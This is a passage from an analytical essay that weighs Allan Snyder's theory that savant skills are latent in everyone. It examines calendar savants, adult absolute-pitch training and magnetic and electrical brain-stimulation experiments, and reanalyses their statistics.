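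The lesion studies by Abraham and Shamay-Tsoory do not depend on network mapping, but their findings on the frontal pole conflict. Kutsche and colleagues propose a direct test: inhibit the right frontal pole of healthy people with magnetic pulses and see whether they become more creative. They wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet done this. Judges would need to score the ideas for usefulness as well as novelty, without knowing who received real stimulation, since people who are less critical of their own ideas could easily produce more unusual ones without producing any better ones.

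## Snyder's theory that savants use information everyone has

Premise 5 of the latency argument is that what holds for acquired savants holds for everyone. Case reports cannot establish this, because the few people who gain a skill after an injury may have been unusual beforehand. Snyder therefore relies on the theory that every healthy brain produces the information savants use but keeps it out of awareness. If this is right, other people lack only access to it.

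The theory is plausible for drawing and for recognising musical notes, because everyone's senses register the relevant detail. It is much less plausible for calendar calculation, because nobody can see or hear the weekday of a date in 1914. A person has to learn it or work it out.

### Privileged access

Snyder trained as a physicist and came to savants through research on vision. *The Inner Savant* (Smolka and Fox, 2002) traces his idea to studies of how people see shape. When someone looks at a ball, the brain works out from subtle shading that it is round, but the person is aware only of a ball. Artists have to do the reverse, using shading to suggest volume. Snyder wondered whether anyone could become aware of the uninterpreted shading, and a few years later he read about savant artists who seemed to do so.

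He and his colleague John Mitchell published the general theory in 1999. In the version Snyder gave ten years later, it works roughly as follows:

1. The brain extracts raw detail from the senses, such as edges, shading and the frequency of a sound.
2. It groups the detail into a concept with a label, such as "horse".
3. The networks that handle concepts inhibit those that handle detail, so the person is aware of the horse but not of the exact angles of its legs.

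Snyder argues that in savants the inhibition fails and the detail reaches awareness, which he calls "privileged access". A savant artist does not have to learn to draw, because the skill consists of "reading off" this detail. Damage to the left anterior temporal lobe, which is important for concepts, could have the same effect in an adult.

Snyder argues that the brain suppresses details because people decide faster from labels. He adds that without grouping details under labels, the amount of detail might overwhelm the brain and slow learning. This is a reasonable account of why people overlook detail, but it doesn't explain why the brain would keep the detail and hide it, as the theory requires. A brain could get the same benefits by discarding the detail once it has the label, and then an injury would have nothing to release.

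### Drawing and estimating

Drawing inspired the theory and still fits it well. At three and a half, Nadia, an autistic girl, began sketching galloping horses from memory as well as a trained adult could. Ordinary four-year-olds usually draw an outline and add the features they know a horse has. Nadia might start with a hoof, then draw the mane and the harness, and only later join them up, with each part in the right place. A child who worked from detail rather than from the concept of a horse might well draw like this. Smolka and Fox also report that autistic children happily copy pictures of impossible scenes, such as M. C. Escher's water flowing uphill, while other children find copying them frustrating.

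However, Nadia drew from memory, so access to what was in front of her eyes would not have been enough to explain her drawings. She must have retained a great deal of detail about horses she had seen earlier, in life or in pictures. Snyder gives no direct evidence that ordinary children retain it too. Nadia also controlled a pen far better than most children her age, and losing a concept would not improve that control.

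Estimating large numbers also fits the theory reasonably well. Snyder cites autistic twins who saw a box of matches fall on the floor and both said "111". The matches were all in view, so anyone looking had the same information. Snyder thinks most people estimate badly because they unconsciously group objects into patterns, and he notes in support that their estimates depend on how the objects are arranged. But according to Smolka and Fox, one of the twins said "37, 37, 37". To give that answer, he had to know that three 37s make 111, which he could not have seen on the floor.

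### Can adults learn absolute pitch?

Snyder treats absolute pitch, or perfect pitch, as a direct result of privileged access. He argues that everyone's hearing separates sounds by frequency, yet absolute pitch "cannot be learned" and is common among savants. He is right about how hearing works. On one well-known account, most people even remember the pitch of notes quite well and fail only at naming them.

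The claim about learning now looks too strong. Wong, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *Learning fast and accurate absolute pitch judgment in adulthood*, offered an unpaid eight-week online course to adults with musical experience. Most of the 48 who started gave up or did too little training. The 12 whose results the researchers analysed trained for about 21 hours on average. They heard piano notes from three octaves and had to click the right name within about two seconds, starting with one note and adding others as they improved. By the end, they could name, on average, seven of the 12 notes with at least 90% accuracy.

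That average comes from the training sessions, and results were less impressive on a separate test without feedback. Successive notes in this test were more than an octave apart, which made it hard to work out one note from the last. The share of correct answers rose from 14% to 32% for piano notes but did not rise significantly for guitar notes, which the participants had not trained on. One man who had passed every level of the course did badly on the test, and said he had used the sample notes as a reference during training to "legally game the training system".

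But two participants got 89% and 78% of the piano notes right, and their correct answers took about a second and a half. That would qualify as absolute pitch in most published studies that use an objective standard. Both had scored 36% before the course, so they had a head start, but they improved gradually over 18 and 21 hours. One of them had not taken up music until the age of 24. Wong and colleagues calculate that about one participant in seven across their studies learned all 12 notes. The participants were keen musicians, so the rate in the general population could be much lower.

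Snyder could say that the training only gave these people access to frequencies their ears had always registered. That is probably right, and it is good evidence that ordinary people have some of the information a savant skill requires. But the trainees gained access through practice, without any damage to their concept networks. Absolute pitch is also an odd example for his theory. Snyder thinks labels hide raw detail, but a person with absolute pitch has connected the raw detail to a label, the name of the note.

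### Working out a date

Calendar calculation is the hardest skill for the theory to explain, and a worked example shows why. Suppose someone asks for the weekday of 31 July 1914. An ordinary year is 52 weeks and one day long, so any date moves forward by one weekday each year, or by two if a leap day comes in between. Over 28 years, it normally moves forward by 28 + 7 = 35 weekdays. This is exactly five weeks, so the calendar repeats. One way to get the answer is:

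1. Add 28 repeatedly to 1914, which gives 1942, 1970, 1998 and 2026. The calendar for 1914 is therefore the same as the one for 2026.
2. Recall that 1 January 2026 was a Thursday.
3. Add up the days from January to June, which come to 181, or 25 weeks and six days. Six weekdays after Thursday is Wednesday, so 1 July was a Wednesday.
4. Go forward four weeks to 29 July, also a Wednesday, and then two more days. The answer is Friday.

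To do this, a person needs to know the 28-year cycle, the lengths of the months and the weekday of at least one date. Someone who had memorised the whole 2026 calendar could skip the last three steps.

The method also gets some dates wrong for reasons that nobody could perceive. It puts 31 July 1886 on a Friday too, because 1886 is 28 years before 1914. But that day was a Saturday, because 1900 was not a leap year under the papal calendar reform of 1582.

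In his 1999 theory, Snyder suggested that all savant skills come from a very fast process in the brain that divides things, including time and space, into equal parts. Even if everyone's brain had this process, people would still have to learn the calendar to work out weekdays. For example, the process could divide the 40,908 days from 31 July 1914 to 31 July 2026 into exactly 5,844 weeks, but it would first need the number of days, which depends on the leap years.

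### How calendar savants do it

Kennedy and Squire (2007), in *An analysis of calendar performance in two autistic calendar savants*, asked a boy, DG, and a man, RN, to name the weekday for more than 1,500 dates each. Both took about five seconds to answer. Their knowledge covered little more than their own lifetimes, as these scores show. Guessing would be right about 14% of the time.

| Savant | Earlier years | Years he knew well | Later years |
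| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DG, born in the late 1980s | 27% (1979–1984) | 94% (1985–2007) | 31% (2008–2018) |
| RN, born in the mid-1960s | 27% (1900–1960) | 78% (1971–1999) | 17% (2008–2020) |

There are only 14 possible calendars, because a year can begin on any of seven weekdays and may or may not be a leap year. The calendar for 1950, for example, is the same as the one for 1978. The years RN knew well included all 14 calendars, so he could have answered questions about almost any year if he had known which years matched, but he apparently did not. He was also much worse at dates in May, June and July than in other months. One would expect such gaps from incomplete learning. Kennedy and Squire conclude that both savants had memorised calendars.

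They also happened to observe DG while he was learning one. He did poorly on dates in 1993 over seven sessions spread across a year. At the eighth session, two and a half weeks after the seventh, his score had jumped from 37% to 96%. Before the jump, he had already learned the weekday of the first of most months and the last of about half of them, though someone who had not been testing him might have thought the knowledge came from nowhere.

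DG's progress is a problem for Snyder's claims that savant skills emerge without training and do not improve with practice. DG knew the calendars of only five years well when testing began, and of 23 a few years later. By the age of 15 he had lost interest in calendars and was memorising highway maps and the weather in various cities. Snyder argues that savant skills must be latent partly because they can fade as a child matures. A change of interest could explain some of those losses, although DG still did well on calendars when Kennedy and Squire last tested him.

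Other savants can answer questions about years far outside their lifetimes, so they must use more than memorised calendars. Donny, a savant, could name the weekday for dates from the year 1 to 9999. Marc Thioux and colleagues, who studied him in 2006, attributed this to many memorised dates, some arithmetic and some knowledge of the calendar's rules. Kennedy and Squire mention savants who described the calendar's 28-year cycle in words, or who wrote down years at 28-year intervals until they reached one they knew.

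The psychologist Richard Cowan reached a similar view from two boys, aged five and six, whose calendar skills were described in Tes, a British education magazine. The boys studied calendars on purpose, but they had also noticed regularities and used them to answer questions. They could handle a range of less than ten years and took more than ten seconds to answer. Cowan also compared adult savants with a professor, whose skills he judged to match or exceed theirs. The professor could handle dates as late as the year 820,000, but unlike the best savants, he struggled to list years in which 1 March fell on a given weekday. Someone who has memorised which years share a calendar can recall such a list, while someone who works forward from a date has to search for it.

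Brain scans of savants have found signs of both memory and calculation. Cowan and the neuroscientist Chris Frith found that two savants used parts of the parietal lobes more for dates than for ordinary arithmetic, which suggests some kind of calculation. An earlier scan of another savant showed activity in frontal and temporal areas that people use for memory. The two results may reflect different methods.

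Ordinary people can learn the basics quickly. In *Savant syndrome has a distinct psychological profile in autism* (2018), Hughes, Ward and colleagues taught 58 adults three rules for the year 2015, including the rule that some months always begin on the same weekday. After about 35 minutes of training, those without autism or a savant skill got about 75% of dates right. They were still much less skilled than DG, since they took more than ten seconds per question and had learned only one year. But the skill's rarity alone is poor evidence that it depends on hidden information, because most people never spend even half an hour learning it.

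### Arithmetic and composition

Mental arithmetic raises much the same difficulty as the calendar. Snyder points out that the brain performs extremely complex processing without conscious effort. To judge distance, for example, it compares the slightly different images from the two eyes. He infers that savants who calculate have gained access to this processing. But the circuit that compares the images takes its input from the eyes, and nothing suggests that a person could use it to multiply two numbers.

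Some of the famous feats are also less demanding than they sound. Smolka and Fox describe a savant called Joseph who, when asked which two numbers multiply to give 1,234,567,890, answered nine and 137,174,210. Doing this instantly in one's head is impressive, but it takes only one division by a single digit, using a method people learn at school.

Snyder describes savant skills as a form of reproduction, says they are normally not creative, and does not really try to explain original music. This is sensible for a theory about access to stored detail, because a new piece is not stored until someone composes it. A pianist who has heard thousands of songs may well have absorbed their chords and rhythms, but still has to choose and arrange them to compose a new one.

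But the restriction creates a problem for premise 5. Snyder's most compelling evidence that everyone has savant skills is their sudden appearance in people like the acquired savants. Several of the best-known acquired cases involve original work. Cicoria composed, Amato improvised, and Anne Adams turned *Boléro* into a painting. If privileged access explains only imitation, it can't account for much of what made these people remarkable.

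### Do savants perceive more than other people?

Laurent Mottron, a psychiatrist in Montreal, agrees with Snyder that perception is central to savant skills but disagrees that other people have the same perceptual information. His account, enhanced perceptual functioning, holds that autistic people's perception is stronger than other people's and plays a larger part in their thinking. Autistic people are better on average at telling musical pitches apart and at finding targets in a cluttered picture, according to *How do we reconcile the seemingly contradictory theories of Gestalt language processing* (2025), a review of autism research. If savants perceive more, other people lack some of the information savants use, and removing an inhibition would not supply what is missing.

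Because better perception alone does not explain how someone learns a calendar, Mottron and his colleagues added "veridical mapping", an ability to notice when two sets of things have the same structure and to link their parts. Bouvet, Donnadieu and colleagues (2014), in *Veridical mapping in savant abilities, absolute pitch, and synesthesia*, illustrate it with FC, an autistic man with both absolute pitch and calendar skill. He named 60 out of 60 notes correctly and gave the right weekday for 18 out of 20 dates. When they asked how he worked out dates, he turned to a piano and said that C was Monday, D was Tuesday, and so on to B for Sunday. The 12 black and white keys of an octave were the months.

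FC's system offers another answer to Snyder's argument that it would be a strange coincidence for the same person to have several unusual skills unless all of them were latent. FC's skills are connected, because he uses the seven notes of the scale to keep track of the seven days of the week, a method he said he came up with himself. His case also shows that observers may know little about how much a savant has practiced. FC's parents had no idea that he could calculate dates until the researchers tested him as an adult, although he had been interested in calendars since he was six.

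FC is one person, and his explanation may be one he came up with later for something he does automatically. *Calendar calculating savants with autism* (Jarrett, 2009) describes a study in which three calendar-calculating savants could not say how they did it. Snyder takes this inability as a sign that savants just see the answer. But people often cannot explain skills they have learned, such as keeping their balance on a bicycle or choosing the right tense of a verb.

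### Attention to detail and obsession

Francesca Happé, a psychologist at King's College London, proposes that a preference for detail over the whole predisposes autistic people to talent. Her view resembles Snyder's but does not require hidden information, since people who attend closely to detail learn more about it. Bouvet and colleagues object that her proposal does not explain how anyone acquires a savant skill. Simon Baron-Cohen and colleagues likewise argue in *Talent in autism* that attention to detail is not enough, and that talented people use it to find rules of the form "if p, then q". The calendar has many such rules, but they are harder to find in improvised music.

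To find out what distinguishes savants from other autistic people, Hughes and colleagues gave questionnaires to 44 autistic adults who reported a savant skill, 36 autistic adults without one, and 31 people with neither autism nor a savant skill. The savants reported greater sensory sensitivity, a stronger drive to analyse systems, and more concern with getting things "just right" than the other autistic people did. They did not report a significantly stronger preference for detail, but the results were too uncertain to rule out a difference in attention to detail.

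These results fit poorly with Snyder's explanation of why most autistic people are not savants. He suggests that savants have autism in its purest form, but the savants scored about the same as the other autistic people on the questionnaire that measured autistic traits. Snyder could reply that the study did not include the people he had in mind, since all the participants could fill in long questionnaires by themselves and most had a diagnosis of Asperger syndrome. The participants also assessed their own savant skills, which nobody tested.

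The training experiment helps to show what sets savants apart. None of its 13 savants already had calendar skill. If they had a special ability to detect regularities, or if their brains gave them raw access to the answer, they should have done better than the other groups. They were no more accurate, and they were considerably slower, taking 18 seconds on the harder questions against 12 for each of the other groups. Hughes and colleagues think the savants were checking their answers, which would fit their wish to get things just right. But the group was small, and the lesson gave everyone the rules. Savants who teach themselves have to discover the rules, and the experiment could not have detected an advantage in doing that.

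Practice has long been the standard explanation for savant skills, and savants' persistence makes it more plausible. Smolka and Fox report that some calendar savants study several days a week with perpetual calendars, which match each year to one of the 14 possible calendars. They also describe a blind man with a mental age of five who could name the weekday of 70% of dates within his lifetime. The psychologist Timothy Rickard estimated that the man could have done this by memorising about 2,000 dates and counting a few days forward or back. People without autism can reach similar extremes. Hughes and colleagues mention "memory athletes" who learn thousands of digits of pi, and the best of them train for thousands of hours.

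Practice explains Nadia's ability less well. She drew her horses at three and a half, too young to have practised for thousands of hours. Also, not everyone who practises obsessively becomes a savant. Some children probably start with an unusual ability or learn unusually fast, but this would make them different from other people, which is the opposite of what premise 5 requires.

### What Snyder could reply

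Snyder could restrict the theory to skills that reproduce what the senses register, such as realistic drawing, absolute pitch and perhaps estimation, and accept that calendar savants learn the calendar. This is the most defensible version, but it gives up the claim that all savant skills are latent in everyone.

Snyder could also argue that privileged access helps people learn. Someone who notices every date on a page without dismissing it as "just a calendar" might find its patterns sooner. In that case, everyone would have the ability to learn quickly, but their concepts would normally interfere with it. This idea is reasonable, and DG offers some support for it. After looking at one month of an unidentified year for one second, he correctly answered 94% of questions about other dates in that year. But he had been studying calendars for years, and RN did poorly on the same task even with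 10 to 30 seconds to look.

One of Snyder's replies is less satisfactory. He distrusts older savants' explanations of their methods because the savants may have picked up concepts about the skill since childhood. That is possible, but he also treats savants' inability to explain what they do as evidence for his theory. If being unable to explain supports the theory and an explanation does not count against it, then asking savants about their methods cannot test it.

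Snyder wrote in 2009 that his hypothesis "remains to be proven" and that other brain networks might be involved. His group had used magnetic pulses to suppress the left anterior temporal lobe of healthy people, to see whether savant-like skills appeared. They had reported some successes, but he called the evidence preliminary and said independent researchers needed to repeat the experiments.

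## Brain-stimulation experiments on healthy volunteers

According to Snyder's theory, the left anterior temporal lobe keeps non-savants from accessing information that savants can use. In 1999 he predicted that briefly suppressing this region would therefore give ordinary people some savant ability. His group and a few others have since tried this with magnetic pulses and weak electric currents. These experiments are the most direct test of premise 5, because the volunteers are ordinary people.

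Some volunteers performed differently, and at least one result is hard to explain by chance. But most of the changes were in drawing style or ordinary tasks, and the results that matter most to the theory have very little independent confirmation.

### Magnetic pulses and weak currents

In transcranial magnetic stimulation, a researcher holds a coil against the volunteer's scalp. A brief, strong current in the coil creates a magnetic pulse, which passes through the skull and sets off a small current in the cortex underneath, making neurons fire. Repetitive stimulation (rTMS) is a long series of these pulses. Low-frequency rTMS, at about one pulse per second or fewer, tends to leave the cortex less active for a while after it stops. Higher frequencies tend to leave it more active.

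Researchers call the effect of low-frequency pulses a "virtual lesion". The term slightly overstates the effect, because the tissue is intact and still works, though less well. The pulses can also affect connected regions. The location is uncertain too. Snyder describes his target as the left anterior temporal lobe, but his first report with five colleagues, *Savant-like skills exposed in normal people by suppressing the left fronto-temporal lobe* (2003), gives the vaguer "left fronto-temporal lobe". If the pulses reached the frontal lobe, any benefit might have come from there, since damage to the outer part of the frontal lobes helped Reverberi's patients with the matchstick puzzle.

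Pulses over the temporal lobe can interfere with concepts, as the theory requires. Snyder cites a 2007 study in which such pulses made healthy people temporarily worse at understanding words and pictures, much as semantic dementia does. It remains to be shown that another ability improves at the same time.

Transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) uses a battery to pass a constant current of one or two milliamps between two damp sponge electrodes on the scalp. The current is too weak to make neurons fire by itself, but it shifts their resting voltage. This shift is usually thought to make neurons near the positive electrode (the anode) fire more readily and those near the negative electrode (the cathode) less readily.

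That account comes largely from research on movement. In *Anodal transcranial direct current stimulation of the right anterior temporal lobe* (2017), Aihara, Ogawa and colleagues note that researchers still dispute whether the cathode reliably suppresses activity when people are thinking rather than moving. In *Facilitate Insight by Non-Invasive Brain Stimulation*, Richard Chi and Snyder acknowledge that the effect may be reversed in 10–20% of people.

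tDCS is also a poor way to test a theory about one brain region, because it is unclear where the current goes. Some of it runs along the scalp without entering the skull, and some spreads through the conductive fluid around the brain. When Aihara and colleagues simulated a current between the two temples, it produced electric fields across wide areas of both temporal lobes. Chi and Snyder accept that if the current spreads this much, their own stimulation probably shifted the balance between the hemispheres rather than acting specifically on the anterior temporal lobes.

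Both methods need a sham condition, because a volunteer who expects to become a better artist may draw more boldly. A tDCS sham is fairly convincing, since people mostly feel the current as a tingling at the start. Chi and Snyder left the current on for 30 seconds and then secretly turned it off. Aihara's group used a similar two-minute sham and asked 24 volunteers which of their two sessions had felt stronger. Ten picked the real one, four picked the sham and ten noticed no difference. If the 14 who chose had been guessing, the chance of ten or more picking the real session would have been about one in eleven, so a few people could probably tell.

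Magnetic pulses are harder to fake because the coil clicks loudly, taps the scalp, and can make the jaw muscles twitch when it is near the temple. A volunteer who has a real session one week and a sham session the next can easily compare them.

### Drawing and proofreading

The 2003 experiment had 11 participants, all right-handed male students. They received low-frequency pulses for 15 minutes and had one minute to draw a dog, a horse or a face from memory. They did this before the pulses, during them, immediately afterwards and 45 minutes later. Four participants' drawings changed markedly in what Snyder calls their "schema", or basic plan. Some of the drawings had returned to normal after 45 minutes. Several participants said they had become more aware of detail around them. One, who described the experience in The New York Times Magazine, could hardly recognise the drawings as his own,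 though he had watched himself make them.

Snyder discusses this result under the heading of "induced drawing skills", but he reports a change in style, which does not establish greater skill. To match the horses that Nadia drew as a small child, a volunteer who normally draws crude horses would have to produce a convincing one, and judges who did not know when each picture was drawn would have to agree that it was better.

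The sham comparison is also weaker than it sounds. Eight of the 11 students had a sham session, but only two of the four whose drawings changed were among them. In those two, the style changed only with the real pulses. That is encouraging, but people who draw the same few subjects repeatedly in little more than an hour may change their approach simply out of boredom.

The same students also looked for errors in familiar proverbs, some of which contained a repeated word such as "the". People usually miss the repetition because they know the proverb. Two students did poorly before the pulses, noticed more of the repeated words during or just after them, and did poorly again 45 minutes later. None of the students improved with the sham.

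A temporary change in how these two people read is a reasonable explanation for the later decline, because a student who had simply learned to look for repeated words should have kept finding them. Both were also among the four whose drawings had changed. This would happen about one time in nine if the two effects were unrelated, so it is only slight evidence of a common cause. Noticing a repeated word is not a savant skill, since anyone can do it by reading slowly, but the result does fit the more modest part of Snyder's theory, that meaning hides detail.

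In a broader test by a separate Australian group, Young, Ridding and Morrell (2004) report in *Switching skills on by turning off part of the brain* that savant-type skills improved in five of 17 people during stimulation of the frontotemporal region. The skills included memory for facts, drawing, mathematics and calendar calculation.

When so many skills are tested, some people will seem to improve by luck. If each person took four unrelated tests, with a 5% chance of a false improvement on each, about 19% of people, or roughly three out of 17, would seem to improve on at least one. The chance of five or more people doing so would be about one in five. The real odds depend on how many tests Young and colleagues gave and how large a gain they required. But they describe "striking improvements" by individuals, and luck explains large gains less well than small ones.

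Calendar calculation is the most surprising item on their list because it depends on learned rules. A volunteer who improved was presumably applying those rules faster or more accurately. That would be a real benefit, but it would not be the release of a hidden skill.

Even taken at face value, these two experiments give premise 5 mixed support, because seven of the 11 people in one and 12 of the 17 in the other showed no such change. Snyder replies that many things can make an rTMS experiment fail. That is true, because skulls and brains vary and the coil may miss its target, but the people who did not respond still provide no evidence that everyone has the ability.

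### Guessing the number of dots

Snyder's group got its best result with a number task inspired partly by Oliver Sacks's story of the twins and the 111 matches. That story now looks doubtful. In December 2025, Rachel Aviv reported in The New Yorker that Sacks had admitted in his journals to making up parts of his case histories, as Psychiatric Times (2026) recounts. When Sacks wrote to a colleague about the twins in 1973, he did not mention any special mathematical skill. The experiment doesn't depend on the story, but the ability it was meant to imitate may never have existed as Sacks described it.

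Twelve right-handed people guessed how many dots were on a screen. Each display showed between 50 and 150 dots for one and a half seconds, too briefly to count them. They made 20 guesses before the pulses, 20 immediately after and 20 an hour later, and did the same in a separate session with sham stimulation. The researchers counted how many guesses came within five of the true number. Ten of the 12 people did better just after the real pulses than before them, and eight of those ten got worse again over the next hour. None of the eight showed this rise and fall in the sham session.

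Snyder gives the probability of such a result by chance as p = 0.001. He does not set out the calculation, but one can reconstruct it:

1. If the pulses do nothing, a person is equally likely to do best before them, just after them or an hour later. The chance of doing best just after is 1/3.
2. The chance that the same person does *not* do best just after the sham is 2/3.
3. The chance of both is 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9. Among 12 people, this should happen to about 2.7.
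4. The chance that it happens to eight or more is the sum, for *k* from 8 to 12, of C(12, *k*) × (2/9)^*k* × (7/9)^(12 − *k*). Here C(12, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people out of 12. The sum is about 0.0012.

This rounds to Snyder's figure, so he probably did a similar calculation. He gives the odds as less than 1 in 1,000 and this calculation gives about 1 in 800, but the difference is unimportant.

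With or without the pulses, people might improve with practice by the second set of guesses, then tire or lose interest by the third. If this happened equally in both sessions, it could not explain much. Let *q* be the chance of doing best in the middle set. The chance of doing so in the real session but not in the sham is then *q*(1 − *q*), which is at most 1/4. Even at 1/4, eight or more people out of 12 would show the pattern only about one time in 360. Practice would be a bigger problem if most people had the real session first, because they might then have had little left to learn by the sham session.

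The researchers could also have measured accuracy in other ways, such as the average error or the number of guesses within ten. Trying several measures and reporting the best one makes a false positive more likely. But they would have needed about 40 such tries to raise the chance of a result this strong to 5%, so selective reporting is unlikely to be the whole explanation either.

A more serious problem is that the calculation tests only whether the two sessions differed, and they differed in more than what happened in the brain. Volunteers who heard and felt real pulses may have been more alert or tried harder, and the excitement would have worn off an hour later. Real pulses over a different part of the head would be a better control, since they feel much more like the real treatment than a sham does. Pulses over the wrong place can impair performance, however. Cappelletti, Barth and colleagues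 (2007), in *rTMS over the intraparietal sulcus disrupts numerosity processing*, made people worse at judging number by stimulating a groove in the parietal lobes that is involved in the task.

Snyder and his colleagues think the pulses stopped people from unconsciously grouping the dots, "like grouping stars into constellations" (quoted in The Psychologist). If they are right, the pulses should help most when the dots form obvious clusters and least when they are spread evenly, which would be easy to check. Alternatively, the pulses may have led the volunteers to guess higher. People tend to underestimate large collections, so higher guesses would have been more accurate without any change in what the volunteers perceived.

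According to Snyder, 99% of the volunteers' estimates were multiples of five, which counts against the idea that they gained access to the exact number of dots. A person who could read off that number should sometimes have said 87 or 111. The volunteers were still making round guesses, which became somewhat better.

### Fewer false memories

In 2009, a team led by Jason Gallate that included Snyder tried to make people's memories more literal. They used a standard test in which people study lists of related words, such as "bed", "rest" and "dream", and later often remember a related word that was not on the list, such as "sleep". Fourteen people received low-frequency pulses over the left anterior temporal lobe between studying the lists and taking the memory test. They had 36% fewer false memories and remembered the real words as well as before. Snyder says the improvement is similar to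 the advantage that people with autism or semantic dementia have over other people.

This result fits the theory better than the drawings do. The error comes from the meaning that the words share, so weakening the brain's grasp of meaning should reduce it. But privileged access should also have helped the volunteers recall the words they had actually seen, and they recalled no more of those than usual. They only made fewer mistakes of one kind, which is closer to losing a misleading habit than to gaining the skill of savants with exceptional memories, who recall more than other people do.

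### Matchsticks and nine dots

Chi and Snyder then tested volunteers on puzzles after electrical stimulation, using the cathode to reduce excitability on the left side of the brain and the anode to increase it on the right. The 60 volunteers first solved 27 matchstick problems that all required changing an X into a V, which makes people tend to keep trying the same kind of solution. After five minutes of stimulation, they had up to six minutes for each of two new problems that needed a different idea. The harder one, which required changing a sign, was the type that Reverberi's patients had been unusually good at.

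Twelve of the 20 people who received the current (60%) solved the harder problem, compared with four of the 20 (20%) in the sham group. The two-tailed test that Chi and Snyder said they would use gives a p-value of 0.022, but their abstract reports the one-tailed value, 0.011. They had not expected such a large effect and called it the strongest cognitive enhancement they knew of from brain stimulation.

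An experiment this small can hardly produce a positive result unless the measured effect is large. With four successes in the sham group, at least 11 of the 20 stimulated people had to succeed for the difference to be significant. If the current had raised the true success rate from 20% to 35%, which would still be a useful gain, the experiment would most likely have missed it unless luck made the effect look much larger. The true effect, if there is one, is therefore probably smaller than a tripling of the success rate.

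A third group of 20 received the current in the opposite direction. This is a better control than the sham, because these people felt the same tingling for just as long. They did about as well as the sham group. Since 21 people solved the problem in total, five must have been in this third group. The difference between the two groups that received real current, 12 out of 20 against five out of 20, has a p-value of about 0.05, so the evidence that the direction of the current matters is borderline. On the easier problem, the two groups did not differ significantly.

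According to the theory of rivalry between the hemispheres, the reversed current should have made people perform worse. Chi and Snyder suggest that people who have just solved 27 similar problems are already as stuck as they can be. *Promoting Creativity Through Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation (tDCS)*, a critical review, similarly suggests that the left anterior temporal lobe was already working at its best. Both explanations are possible, but they were proposed after the result and need separate tests.

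The current also helped with the easier problem, which 85% of the stimulated group solved, compared with 45% of the sham group. Brain damage had not helped patients with that type of problem, so the stimulation did not simply copy the effect of a lesion. Chi and Snyder say they cannot tell whether the benefit came from suppressing the left side, exciting the right or both. This matters for the latent-capacity hypothesis because only suppressing the left side would release something it had been holding back.

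Their second experiment, published in 2012, used the nine-dot puzzle. The solver must connect a three-by-three square of dots with four straight lines without lifting the pen. Most people fail because they assume the lines must stay inside the square. Nobody solved it with sham stimulation, but 14 of the 33 people who received the same kind of current as before solved it. Treffert wrote in Scientific American that Chi and Snyder had induced "savantlike abilities", and that their work was some evidence for his sequence of recruitment, rewiring and release.

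That reading is generous. Puzzle-solving is not among the five areas in which Treffert himself says savant skills occur, and savants are not known for seeing past false assumptions. The current ran for minutes, which left little time for the brain to rewire. As with the matchstick puzzles, the volunteers lacked only one idea, which was to go outside the square.

### Have other researchers found the same?

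Young and colleagues are the only other group known to have reported an effect on drawing, and their paper came out five years before Snyder called for independent replication. No independent group is known to have reproduced the dot-guessing result. A failed attempt could easily have gone unpublished, so the lack of negative reports is not reassuring.

Other researchers have taken more interest in the puzzles. Aihara and colleagues tested 63 people with a real current on one day and a sham on another, at least a week apart. Comparing each person with themselves usually makes an effect easier to detect, because it removes the differences between people. About half the volunteers had electrodes over both temporal lobes, as in Chi and Snyder's experiments. The rest had the cathode on the left cheek, so that hardly any current reached the left side of the brain.

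The current had no significant effect on performance on either matchstick or word puzzles. On the word puzzles, people with electrodes on both sides solved an average of 7.3 with the real current and 7.8 with the sham. This is evidence against a large benefit, but the uncertainty is too wide to rule out a small one.

The matchstick result is almost no evidence either way, as Aihara's group acknowledge. Each session had only two matchstick problems, and only three people ever solved the harder type, which involved changing a sign. All three did so with the real current, as Chi and Snyder would have predicted, but three people are far too few to draw a conclusion from. The volunteers also had four minutes per problem instead of six, and the numerals were Arabic because Roman ones are rare in Japan.

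Salvi, Beeman and colleagues (2020), in *TDCS to the right anterior temporal lobe facilitates insight problem-solving*, describe this as a failed replication with 19 matchstick problems per session. But the 19 problems were for the training day, when nobody received any current. Their description makes the test that Chi and Snyder's result failed seem much harder than it was.

Salvi's own experiment had a positive result. The team gave 109 people 120 word puzzles, with 15 seconds for each. The solver looks for a word that goes with three others. For "pine", "crab" and "sauce", the answer is "apple". The team surrounded the anode with a ring of four cathodes, which confines the current to a smaller area than two large sponge electrodes do. The experimenter who gave the instructions and recorded the answers did not know who was receiving real stimulation. In Chi and Snyder's experiment, somebody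 raised and lowered the current by hand and so must have known.

The table shows the average share of puzzles that each group solved.

| Stimulation | Before | During | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right anterior temporal lobe | 38.1% | 45.6% | 46.0% |
| Left frontal pole | 35.3% | 39.6% | 37.9% |
| Sham | 36.1% | 36.9% | 36.9% |

People solved three more puzzles out of 40 during stimulation over the right temporal lobe than they had before it, while the sham group barely improved. The groups differed significantly in how much they changed over time (p = 0.01), which is the right comparison to make. The advantage over the other real stimulation was smaller, between one and two puzzles during the current. Salvi and colleagues report only two of 18 follow-up comparisons as significant, both within the right temporal group, so the evidence that this location is special is not very strong.

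This is the best of the electrical experiments, and it makes the claim that stimulation can help people solve puzzles more likely to be true. It gives little support to Snyder's theory, because Salvi's team excited the right temporal lobe and did not try to suppress the left. If exciting the right is enough, Chi and Snyder's volunteers may have benefited for the same reason, without any release from inhibition. The task also fits the theory poorly, because people have to connect meanings to find that "apple" goes with "pine", "crab" and "sauce", and Snyder's theory is that savants see more because meanings interfere less.

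An experiment with alternating current supports the same conclusion. In *Gamma tACS over the temporal lobe increases the occurrence of Eureka! moments*, Santarnecchi and colleagues report that 31 people were more accurate on a verbal insight task while a 40 Hz current was applied over the right temporal lobe. Salvi's team reported no significant benefit for rebus puzzles, in which pictures or the arrangement of letters stand for a phrase. Electrical recordings afterwards showed more activity at the stimulation frequency over both temporal lobes, so the effects of stimulating one side are not confined to that side.

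Findings from elsewhere in the brain are harder to reconcile. Salvi's team describe two experiments in which exciting the left lateral frontal lobe helped people solve word puzzles, and one in which suppressing it helped with matchstick problems. When another group suppressed the left prefrontal cortex, people became better at thinking of unusual uses for objects, but not common uses. These results could all be right, because the lateral frontal cortex seems to help with some tasks and hinder others, as the lesion studies suggested. But if researchers can explain a benefit from either raising or lowering activity in the same region, an improvement alone is weak support for any particular theory.

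In 2015, Jared Horvath and colleagues pooled experiments in which healthy people had a single session of tDCS, and found no reliable effect on thinking or memory. Other researchers objected to how they combined the data. Pooling very different tasks can hide an effect that occurs in only some of them, so the review does not refute Salvi's later result. But it is a good reason not to believe a dramatic effect from one small experiment until other researchers have replicated it.

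### Release or faster learning?
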